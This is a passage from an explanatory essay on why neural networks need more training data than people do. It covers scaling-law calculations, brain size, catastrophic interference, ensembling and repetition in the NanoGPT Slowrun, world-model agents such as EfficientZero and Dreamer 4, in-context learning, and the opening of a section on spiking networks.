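The last row shows how little text an infinitely large model would need to match Chinchilla. Its size term is zero, so its data term can be as large as Chinchilla's two terms combined, 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.1567. That is 2.084 times Chinchilla's data term of 0.0752, so the infinite model would need 2.084^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4 times less text, or about 188 billion tokens. As a check, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to a different body of web text, and its numbers give 7.2 times less.

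### Does the brain learn from less because it is bigger?

The LessWrong essay treats each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) as a parameter. It argues that evolution faced the opposite constraint from AI developers. An animal can experience only so much in a lifetime, while a larger brain needs only more food, so brains ended up with an enormous number of parameters (N) and very little data (D).

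According to the corrected formula, a model with 150 trillion parameters would need 6.7 times less text than Chinchilla to match its performance. An infinitely large model would need 7.4 times less, so the estimate barely changes whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter or a thousand. Either way, the model would need about 200 billion tokens, roughly 1,500 times the number of words a child hears. A child doesn't know everything Chinchilla does, so this ratio has the same flaw as the other comparisons of raw word counts. A sevenfold reduction would close only a small part of a 100,000-fold gap, but a large part of the 20- to 40-fold gap that research on in-context learning suggests.

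Making a model infinitely large reduces the data it needs by nearly the same factor for any model whose developer has split computation well between size and data. At the best split, the size term is β/α times the data term, where α and β are the exponents on N and D. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1 + β/α times as large for the same loss, which reduces the data needed by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the corrected exponents, this factor is 7.1. Fitting other sets of training runs, or using a formula with a different shape, gives different exponents.

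Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla formula errs when text is very scarce or very plentiful for a model's size, because it treats size and data as independent. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, usually between 0.31 and 0.45 in their fits, so that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. The expression for the saving stays the same, because two models with equal loss still have equal sums inside the bracket. Their fitted exponents give these savings from infinite size:

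| Training runs | Chinchilla formula | Formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues' own (134 runs) | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Farseer, an earlier collection (404 runs) | 14 | 7.7 |

On the original Chinchilla runs, k is closer to 1 and the two formulas are about equally accurate. So the estimates range from about 3-fold to 14-fold, and 7-fold is a reasonable middle value.

Even this range may be too narrow, since nobody has trained a network close to the size of a brain on as little data as a child gets. If synapses count as parameters, a child's 100 million words and 150 trillion synapses come to about one token per million parameters. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues leaves out the five runs closest to this ratio, which had under 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those runs did worse than the fit would predict, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar amounts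 of computation.

Extrapolating even to more ordinary models is risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They looked for all the versions of the formula that fit the runs at least as well as the one the standard method produces, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest run's computation. Their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

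The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Kim, Kotha and colleagues in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*. They trained networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, not much more language than a child encounters. With the usual settings, the largest network did worse than one less than half its size because it overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training text. When they raised the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, to about 30 times its usual value, loss fell steadily with size, and the largest network did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times the data. They estimate that an infinitely large network would raise this figure to 2.29.

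This saving is smaller than sevenfold partly because the baseline networks were already large for the amount of text. It also combines the effects of size and better settings. The experiment shows no sign of a thousandfold saving, but it shows that larger networks need less data at the amounts of text children learn from, provided something stops the networks from overfitting.

There is also some biological evidence against the size explanation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that if large networks learn more from each example, large-brained animals should grow up quickly, but primates, elephants and whales tend to have long childhoods. Byrnes concedes that the size explanation "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong, because brains differ from very large language models in too many other ways. For instance, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the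 cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

### Small models are cheaper to run

Model size does help explain why recent training runs use trillions of tokens, because developers now deliberately train models that are small for their amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay for every answer the finished model gives, and smaller models cost less to run. According to Kim and colleagues, developers now use as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter.

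A hypothetical model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has exactly that ratio. By the corrected formula, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 332 billion tokens, 45 times less text. Training it would also take only a fifth of the computation, since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. But running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, so the larger model would need over nine times as much computation for each answer. After about 4 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less computation overall, including training. A popular chatbot can process that many tokens.

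The factor of 45 is only a rough guide, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times as many as in the largest run used to fit the formula. But it suggests that developers use much of the text in current training runs because of their budgets, rather than because of how well networks can learn. They could have afforded to train a larger model on less text, but a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run.

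The LessWrong essay similarly argues that more driving data may partly make up for the small networks in self-driving cars. The computer in Tesla's current cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Training a much larger driving network on fewer miles would test the argument, but nobody has published such a test.

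Developers of language models may soon have more reason to economize on data than on computation. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%.

### When data vary in many directions

One mathematical reason the data term falls so slowly is that examples spread out thinly when they can differ in many independent ways.

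Suppose a learner has to predict the temperature at any point along a one-metre rod, and assumes that nearby points have similar temperatures. Measuring every 10 centimetres takes about 10 examples. At the same spacing, a one-metre square plate takes about 100, a cube takes about 1,000, and a ten-dimensional space takes about 10 billion. Halving the spacing doubles the number of examples for the rod but multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten dimensions.

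Real measurements are noisy, which changes the exact rate. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out the best rate that any method can guarantee:

expected squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s + d))

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of independent directions, and s is the smoothness of the function, roughly how many times one can differentiate it before it becomes irregular. To halve the squared error, the learner needs 2^((2s + d)/2s) times as many examples:

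| Directions (d) | Rough function (s = 1) | Very smooth function (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 2 quadrillion times | 64 times |

This result holds for any learner that assumes only that the function is smooth, whatever its units are made of. A learner with a better prior can need far fewer examples. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values that can vary, and by this formula it would be impossible to learn to recognise a cat in one. Networks do learn this, so photographs of real things must vary in far fewer ways that matter, such as the camera angle, the lighting and the animal's pose.

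The formula also correctly gives a power law for language models, but this is weaker support than it looks. The Chinchilla law's exponent of 0.3658 would fit text that varies in about 3.5 directions with s = 1, or in 35 directions with s = 10. Nobody knows s for language, or whether it makes sense to treat a sentence as a point in a smooth space. Having many directions of variation certainly slows learning, but we can only guess how much of the data term it causes.

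### Rare facts

Learning from language is also slow because many facts have to be learned one at a time. For example, no learner can work out a country's capital from the capitals of fifty others.

If a fact appears in one of every million documents, a learner that reads a million documents has a 37% chance of never seeing it. After three million documents, the chance is 5%. A fact ten times rarer takes ten times as much reading, and there are far more rare facts than common ones.

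A simple model shows how this affects a learning curve. Suppose the k-th most common fact appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and a learner knows a fact once it has seen it. After reading eight times as much text, the learner will have seen about four times as many facts, because 4^1.5 = 8. But the new facts are rarer, so the share of questions it can't answer only halves. Each further halving takes another eightfold increase in reading. The error therefore follows a power law, even though the learner needs only one example of each fact.

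This argument can be tested because it links the scaling law's exponents for network size and data. If each fact also takes up a fixed number of parameters and the network stores the most common facts first, the error should fall faster with size than with data. An exponent of α for size implies α/(1 + α) for data. Besiroglu and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.348, which implies 0.26 for data, but their data exponent was 0.37. Kim and colleagues, who used stronger weight decay, found a size exponent of about 1.02, which implies 0.5 for data, but their data exponent was about 0.24. The first data exponent is higher than predicted and the second is lower, so either the simple version of the theory is wrong or the fitted exponents depend too much on training methods to test it.

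The basic point about rare facts hardly depends on a scaling law, however. It helps explain why a model needs so much text to learn all the things no child knows, but it doesn't explain why a model would need more than a person does to learn the same few things.

### Small steps and overwriting

Gradient descent itself may waste examples, because it changes the weights only slightly at each step. Larger changes would let the network learn more from each example but would also damage what it has already learned.

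Suppose a unit predicts whether an animal can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has one weight for "is a bird" and one for "is a penguin", and it adds up the weights that apply. After learning about robins, its weights are 1 and 0, so it correctly outputs 1 for a robin. For a penguin, both weights apply and add up to 1, which is wrong.

One large step can correct this error completely. Both weights contributed equally to it, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.5, to 0.5 and −0.5. The unit now correctly outputs 0 for the penguin, but training on this one example has also halved its output for the robin, from the correct value of 1 to 0.5.

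Small steps solve the problem only if the training mixes robins and penguins. If each step removes a tenth of the error, 22 penguins in a row bring the penguin's output below 0.1 but lower the robin's to 0.55. When robins and penguins alternate, the robin's output dips to about 0.8 and then recovers as the weights move towards 1 and −1, which give the right answer for both. But it then takes 54 penguins and 54 robins to get the penguin's output below 0.1, instead of the one penguin needed when a single step removes the whole error.

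Psychologists call this damage catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. As the network learned to add two, it rapidly lost the ability to add one.

A network that learns slowly doesn't necessarily need more distinct examples, because it can see the same example many times. The 54 penguins, for instance, could all be the same penguin. But slow learning does mean that a network needs more distinct examples if it sees most of its data only once, as has often been the case with language models.

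Gwern believes that large pretrained models have so many parameters that new learning no longer erases the old. He reports that models such as GPT-3 routinely memorise whole pages of text after a single training pass, which people can hardly ever do. Yet in the same essay he describes language models as constantly memorising and forgetting individual examples during training. Both could be true if large networks keep their general abilities but lose particular facts. This interference would then mainly increase the number of times a rare fact has to appear, and it would be a weaker explanation for slow progress on grammar or reasoning.

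### Fast and slow memory

People can learn from a single event without forgetting what they already know. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this with two complementary memory systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly and uses different cells for each to keep them separate. The neocortex, the large folded outer layer, learns slowly and stores general knowledge in connections that many memories share. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, which gradually combines them with older knowledge.

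In the example above, the hippocampus would store the single penguin immediately. It could then replay that memory 54 times, in between memories of robins, and the neocortex would learn about penguins from that one penguin.

Evidence from brain injuries supports the division of labour. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he kept many old ones and could still learn new movements through practice. Recordings from rats also show cells in the hippocampus firing during sleep in the same order as they did during an earlier run through a maze.

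There is good evidence that the brain has a fast and a slow learning system, but nobody has shown how much data this saves. Replaying an experience can't add information that the experience lacked. Replay also can't explain why people learn the underlying rule from a few examples, rather than remembering only the examples.

In-context learning is a language model's rough equivalent of the fast system. According to the LessWrong essay, a leading model shown one example of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly. This learning changes no weights, so it overwrites nothing. But the model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, because nothing replays the conversation into its weights. On this view, current models lack a good way to move knowledge from the fast system to the slow one.

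### Choosing one's own examples

A language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next, while a child can ask a question or poke something to see what happens. In some tasks, choosing what to test greatly reduces the number of examples needed. For example, a learner might want to find the temperature at which a wax melts, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. At random temperatures, this would take a thousand tests or more. A learner who chooses can test 50 degrees, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and finish in ten tests, because each one halves the remaining range. Doubling the precision would take only one more test, while random testing would need twice as many.

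Gwern accepts that this could in theory account for the entire gap between people and machines, but doubts that it does, because children choose their examples badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. As a child, he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound effect hilarious. An adult who thought carefully about what to try next would learn much faster.

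These are anecdotes, and a child may learn more from the two-hundredth viewing than an adult can see. A commenter on the LessWrong essay makes a more modest case for self-directed learning, which doesn't require children to be exceptionally good at choosing what to learn from. People practise by doing things themselves, so they get feedback on their own mistakes. A model in pretraining learns mostly from sentences that other people wrote, including many it could already predict. The commenter expects training models on their own attempts to make them more sample-efficient.

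A related idea is that children learn quickly because adults give them easy examples first. The LessWrong essay casts doubt on this, noting that BabyLM entrants who ordered their training text in a similar way gained little. That is evidence against a fixed order chosen by someone else, but a learner that picks its own next example could still do better.

### Gwern's catapulting hypothesis

Gwern has proposed an explanation that combines several of these causes, although he rates it "unlikely". He suggests that the brain is an extremely large network that learns in very large steps from a small, varied set of experiences. Current networks do roughly the opposite, and settle on the nearest set of weights that predicts the training data well, which is usually a mixture of memorised examples and shortcuts. Large steps would keep "catapulting" the network out of such solutions until it landed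 on a simpler and more general one.

His main evidence is grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic problems until it had memorised every answer, but it still failed almost every problem it had not seen. After much more training, it began to solve the new problems too, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes this change more likely because memorising takes larger weights than following a simple rule.

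The hypothesis would also explain some odd facts about people. A network that keeps making large changes to its weights would remember few details, much as adults forget most of their early childhood. It would go through bursts of improvement separated by periods of strange mistakes, as children seem to. It might also need sleep, if it had to shrink its overgrown connections all at once while they were not in use. But these similarities are easy to find after the fact, and each has other possible explanations.

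The proposal appears to conflict with the evidence on overwriting, because large steps make a network forget. Gwern accepts the forgetting in exchange for better generalisation, and relies on the network being very large to provide routes from one solution to another. He estimates that a proper test might need around 100 trillion parameters and only about 100 million words of text. Nobody has trained such a network. He suggests testing the idea first on arithmetic, using only the hardest problems, to see whether large steps improve the exponent of the scaling law.

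Kim and colleagues found that a network too large for its data generalises better under heavy weight decay, as Gwern would expect. But the best step size in their experiments was smaller for larger networks, at 0.001 for 600 million parameters and above, compared with 0.003 for smaller ones. Loss also fell smoothly as network size increased, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. These results don't rule out Gwern's hypothesis, because their largest network was some 70,000 times smaller than the one he has in mind and they didn't test his schedule of alternating large and small steps. The hypothesis would also be hard to refute because it predicts that a successful run will look like a failure until near the end.

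## How far can conventional networks cut their need for data?

Kim and colleagues used heavy weight decay to match the usual method with about half the text. This is one of several ways to get more out of a fixed set of examples, most of which use extra computation to make up for limited data. A developer can train for longer on the same text, train several networks on it, or let an agent practise inside a learned simulation. Sample efficiency would be a reason to use SNNs only if they beat these methods.

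### Repeated passes over the same text

The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found in 2023 that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. The paper fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text can replace:

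effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the distinct text, and sixteen are worth 10.6 times. The formula's upper limit is 16.4 times, however many passes the network makes.

Four passes over a small corpus take the same computation as one pass over a corpus four times as large. A developer with enough computation to train on the larger corpus therefore gives up almost nothing by repeating the smaller one instead.

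The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes, because it doesn't allow for extra passes doing harm. Kim and colleagues found that a network with 300 million parameters eventually overfitted and got worse when they kept training it on the same 200 million tokens. They point out that the 2023 paper acknowledges this problem and excludes most of its overfitted runs from the fit.

### Averaging several networks

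Kim and colleagues' baseline already includes repetition. For each network size, they chose the best number of passes over the data and step size under the usual weak weight decay, so the savings they report are in addition to those from repetition.

Their largest reduction in the data needed comes from ensembling, or training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Suppose one network gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. The loss from averaged probabilities is never higher than the networks' average loss, and averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result, which has a similar effect.

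The networks in their ensembles share the same 200 million tokens and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. Even so, averaging the outputs of three 300-million-parameter networks gave better results than the estimated limit for a single infinitely large network. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that a network could often predict the right answer from any of several features. A single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best ensembles consisted of networks that had each overfitted slightly.

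| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saving | Measured or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters, heavy weight decay | 2.09 times | measured |
| One infinitely large network, heavy weight decay | 2.29 times | estimated |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | measured |
| Infinitely many infinitely large networks | 5.17 times | estimated |

The 3.75-fold data saving is a safer figure than the headline 5.17-fold saving because it comes from an ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained. The 5.17-fold figure is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves.

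If each of the five networks made 16 passes over the training data, as the paper's rule for ensembles suggests, training them took about 47 times as many operations as training the best baseline network, which had 600 million parameters and made four passes. Each prediction also takes nearly 12 times as many operations, because all five networks have to run.

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, can remove most of the computation needed to run an ensemble, although the developer still has to train the ensemble first. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks, then trained a new network of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new network's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network they had trained directly at that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and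 took an eighth of the computation to run.

Besides reaching a lower loss, the best ensemble outperformed the best baseline network by an average of 9% on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge.

The paper's first version also reports a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed to train an existing model further. Eight copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and together scored 40.6% on mathematics tests. A single copy scored 39.2% after 73 billion tokens, but it used settings from earlier work. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text was enough to raise a single copy's score at 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the apparent reduction may come from better settings, which might have helped the 73-billion-token run too.

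### The NanoGPT Slowrun

A larger claim comes from a public contest that the research lab Q Labs opened in February 2026. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss. Some tracks limit computing time, but one allows nearly unlimited computation. On 19 March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

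The standard model is nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Q Labs, lists nanochat's best loss for amounts of text from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. In the paper, a contest entry's saving is the number of tokens nanochat would need to reach the same loss, divided by 100 million. The table applies this method to four entries from the contest's record list. Q Labs puts the cost of the first entry at about $12, and the other costs assume the same price per hour on a graphics processor (GPU).

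| Date (2026) | Entry | Loss | Saving | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | one network | 3.402 | 3.9 times | 6 | $12 |
| 27 February | eight networks | 3.264 | 5.2 times | 54 | $100 |
| 19 March | larger ensemble, better design | 3.045 | 10 times | 700 | $1,300 |
| 23 April | more networks, further changes | 3.001 | 12 times | 2,200 | $4,200 |

According to Q Labs, one hour on eight GPUs is about 100 times the computation nanochat uses for a single pass over the 100 million tokens. By that measure, the March entry used nearly 9,000 times the computation of that single pass. Where more text is available, training on ten times as much would take far less computation than the March entry did.

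Q Labs' tenfold saving is measured against nanochat, a much weaker baseline at 100 million tokens, so it doesn't mean that Q Labs did twice as well as Kim and colleagues. Nanochat's loss there is 4.73. Mandal and colleagues report a loss of 3.80 after ordinary training of their own network for one pass over the same amount of text, which is already a 2.3-fold saving. After four ordinary passes the loss is 3.37, a fourfold saving. The better network and a few repetitions therefore account for the first factor of four, and hundreds of further passes and averaging many networks account for roughly another factor of three.

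Mandal and colleagues' method, q0, reduces the computation needed by getting many networks from each training run. The size of the training steps rises and falls in cycles of two passes over the text. Large steps at the start of a cycle push the network away from its current solution, and smaller steps then let it settle into another. The program saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle and later averages the copies' predictions. Alternating large and small steps resembles Gwern's proposal to catapult a network from one solution to the next, but q0 averages many solutions, whereas Gwern expects the network eventually to land on one simple solution.

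Each new copy also learns partly by imitating the previous one. The previous copy gives a probability for every possible next word, while the text shows only the word that actually came next. Without this imitation, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, which lowers the data saving from about 12-fold to 10.8-fold.

With these changes, 56 passes did as well as 256 passes divided among eight separately trained networks. At 256 passes, q0 reached a 12-fold saving. The largest run used almost four times as many passes, 960, but only increased the saving to 12.9-fold.

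Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold saving based on average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. This estimate is less reliable than the one based on loss. The largest q0 ensemble scored 66.0% and the ordinary ensemble 64.4%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points, while the standard error on a single test is about one point. On one of the three tests, the 960-pass run scored lower than the 256-pass run.

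### Training on generated data

Another way to stretch a small corpus is to generate more text from it. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) first finds pairs of related documents in the corpus. A language model trained on the corpus then learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. This model is applied to every document to produce a large body of new text, and a fresh model trains on the old and new text together.

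For example, ordinary pretraining mostly misses what two separate articles about the same theorem have in common, because it predicts each document on its own. Learning to write one article from the other uses that relation. The paper compared this method with repeating the original text, with the same amount of computation for training the final model. The gain was up to 60% of what the model would have gained from 20 times as much real text. This doesn't mean a 12-fold saving in data, because the first part of the extra text helps more than the last part.

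A more surprising proposal is to start training on data that isn't language. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) re-examines two versions. The first uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells where, at each step, the same rule sets every cell's new value from the values of its neighbours. Researchers create the rule at random, run the grid forward, and turn the successive grids into a string of tokens. To predict the next token, the network has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids. The second version uses strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must have a matching closing one, in the way that the beginning of a sentence can require a certain word much later.

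Researchers hope the network learns general habits, such as looking for rules and tracking distant connections, and then needs less text to learn a language. Earlier work supported this. In one experiment, training first on 164 million tokens from cellular automata lowered a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 5.7%. In another, a model trained first on brackets reached the same loss with a third fewer tokens in total.

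Stern and colleagues repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then gave the weights that represent the model's tokens much smaller random starting values. This improved the model trained without cellular automata by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. The original improvement had been measured against a baseline with poor starting weights.

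With well-chosen starting weights, both kinds of artificial data still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much as a child hears. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. In these experiments, training on the artificial data required computation beyond that used for the text.

When Stern and colleagues fixed the total computation, using some of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss than using all of it on text. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, which text-only training had to repeat. However, that test probably had enough computation for only a few passes over the text, and repetition works best in that range. The test therefore doesn't show whether artificial data would help after hundreds of passes, when repetition has stopped working.

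The networks also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as the training on text began. Mixing a little artificial data into every batch prevented this but didn't significantly improve the networks' predictions of text.

This reversal is a reason for caution when comparing SNNs with conventional networks. Changing the starting weights had a larger effect than the claimed benefit of the cellular automata, so an SNN that needs half as many examples as a poorly tuned conventional network may have no advantage over a well-tuned one.

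### Practising inside a world model

Agents that learn by trial and error can save real experience by learning a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and using it to plan or practise. EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in a video game as follows:

1. One network compresses the last few screens into a list of numbers called the state.
2. A second network takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and any points scored.
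3. Further networks estimate which moves are promising and how many points will follow from a state.
4. Before each move, the agent chains these predictions together to look several moves ahead along different paths. It then chooses a move that leads to a good predicted outcome.
5. The agent stores what really happened and repeatedly trains all its networks on the stored play.

An agent without a world model learns mainly from the points it scores, which may be rare. A world model can learn from every screen, because each one shows whether the previous prediction was right. Planning also makes old experience more useful, because once the networks have improved, the agent can search again from an earlier position and find a better move than the one it played. These gains require more computation, since every real move takes many runs of the networks and training goes over the same play many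 times.

The usual test is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games. A move lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the total is 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. The score for each game is

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

so 0 means no better than random moves and 1 means as good as the human. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. This makes Atari 100k one of the few tests in which the person and the machine have had similar amounts of practice, although the tester also brought a lifetime of experience.

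The first agent tested in this way, SimPLe, had a median score of 0.14 in 2019. EfficientZero V2 has a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, and it beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games. The mean is much higher than the median because the agent far outscored the tester in a few games. In Breakout, which rewards fast and precise reactions, it scored more than ten times as much as the tester.

It lost in the other 11 games, some of them badly. In Seaquest, where the player rescues divers and must surface before the submarine runs out of air, it scored less than a tenth of the human score. In Private Eye, where a detective searches a city for clues and takes them to the right places, it scored almost nothing. Rewards in Private Eye are so far apart that an agent may never find the right sequence of actions in two hours, and a world model doesn't help until the agent has found a reward to plan for.

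The benchmark's 100,000 moves also exclude the play that researchers used to choose their agents' design and settings, and they have developed agents on the same 26 games for years. The games were chosen because earlier learning agents could make progress in them, which excluded some that are notoriously hard to explore. The result is therefore good evidence that a conventional network can learn many simple games as quickly as a person, but not that it can do so in a new kind of game.

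Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learns to play Minecraft, a much more complicated game. It first learns a world model with about 2 billion parameters from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learns to imitate the human players, and finally improves by practising inside the world model, where it receives rewards for reaching goals such as chopping wood or making a tool. It doesn't play the real game until it is tested.

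The hardest goal in that test was to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 managed it in 0.7% of its attempts, each lasting up to an hour. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of attempts, and a stone pickaxe in more than 90%. It did better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from about 270,000 hours of video, roughly 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

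Most of the recordings don't need to include the players' keystrokes. With keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model learned the effects of actions almost as well as when it had them for every hour. Ordinary video is much easier to collect than video with keystrokes, so the number of hours that need keystrokes could matter more in practice than the total number of hours.

Still, Franco and Gershenson say a young child learns to do well in Minecraft in a few hours, and 2,541 hours is hundreds of times longer. Byrnes would also count the imagined practice, which that figure excludes.

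### In-context learning

Language models can learn some tasks from very few examples after pretraining. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by putting worked examples in front of each question, without changing the model's weights. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64.

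Pretraining produces this ability because text is full of local patterns. If an article introduces an invented name, or a table lists countries and their capitals, the best way to predict what comes next is to use what came earlier. Over billions of such cases, gradient descent slowly shapes the weights into a procedure for finding patterns in the input. The network can then learn from examples in a single pass over the prompt because it already has this procedure.

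Overall sample efficiency therefore depends on how many tasks share the pretraining. If pretraining takes P tokens and the model later learns m tasks from k tokens each, the average is P/m + k tokens per task. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and a million tasks, the average is at least 15 million tokens per task, however short the prompts are. With a trillion tasks, it is 15 tokens plus the prompt.

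Examples in a prompt may also bring out a skill the model already has rather than teach it a new one. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and the performance of the models they tested barely fell. The examples had mostly shown the models what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take. But in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with every answer reversed, such as calling positive film reviews negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal but large ones followed it, so large models, at least, can learn something from a prompt that contradicts their pretraining.

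Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a harder test because almost none of it is on the web. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt, and reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A later study of similar tests found that most of the benefit came from the translated sentences and little from the book's explanations of grammar. Both the person and the model already knew at least one language very well, so both started with strong priors.

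Pretraining can also use artificial data. TabPFN, a network for making predictions from tables, trains on millions of tables that a program generates from random rules. It can then take a real table with up to 10,000 rows and make predictions for new rows in seconds, without changing its weights. A 2025 paper in *Nature* reported that it beat the best conventional methods even after their settings were tuned for four hours. Artificial data seems to work much better here than cellular automata did for language, probably because the artificial tables closely resemble real ones.

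### Do the savings persist at larger scales?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving was at least fivefold each time. They fitted a scaling law to each method and found data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If two methods have exactly the same exponent and floor, one always needs the same fraction of the other's data. The fitted values are close, so Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist.

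Small differences in the exponent or floor could change that prediction substantially at larger scales. A modern model may train on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as 200 million. If the better method had an exponent of 0.23 and the baseline had 0.24, with equal floors, a 5.17-fold saving would shrink to about 3.2-fold at that scale. Swapping the exponents would make it grow to 8.4-fold. The floor matters even more. With middle values for the exponent and floor, the baseline's loss at 15 trillion tokens would be only 0.13 above the floor. The fitted floors differ by up to 0.07, more than half of that gap, so we can't tell from experiments on this scale whether the saving would grow or disappear.

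Cost is a more immediate obstacle. To keep the same proportions, the networks and the text would each have to be 75,000 times larger, and the computation would grow by the product of the two, about 5.6 billion times. Nobody can afford that, so developers of the largest models could use only milder versions of these methods.

Results differ on whether artificial data still helps at larger scales. Stern and colleagues found that cellular automata and brackets clearly helped at 100 million tokens but no longer did at a billion. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining still helped in runs of up to a trillion tokens, counting generated and repeated text. There is no comparable test of the Slowrun methods, and Q Labs calls their behaviour at larger scales "an open empirical question".

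## Is there a theoretical reason for spikes to save data?

SNNs could also use most of the methods that help conventional networks learn from less data, such as repeated passes and averaging, so spikes would have to provide an additional saving. Any mathematical argument that they do has to distinguish between which functions a network can represent, how many units it needs to represent them, and how many examples it needs to learn them.

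Neither spiking nor conventional networks have an advantage in which continuous functions they can represent. Both are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The computer scientist Wolfgang Maass, who developed much of the early theory, shows in *On the relevance of time in neural computation and learning* (2001) that an SNN can imitate a standard type of conventional network with only a fixed number of extra neurons. *Sustainable AI*, a survey of the mathematics of SNNs by Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), points out that a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that runs for a single time step is a conventional network with on/off units.

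### One neuron that detects coincidences

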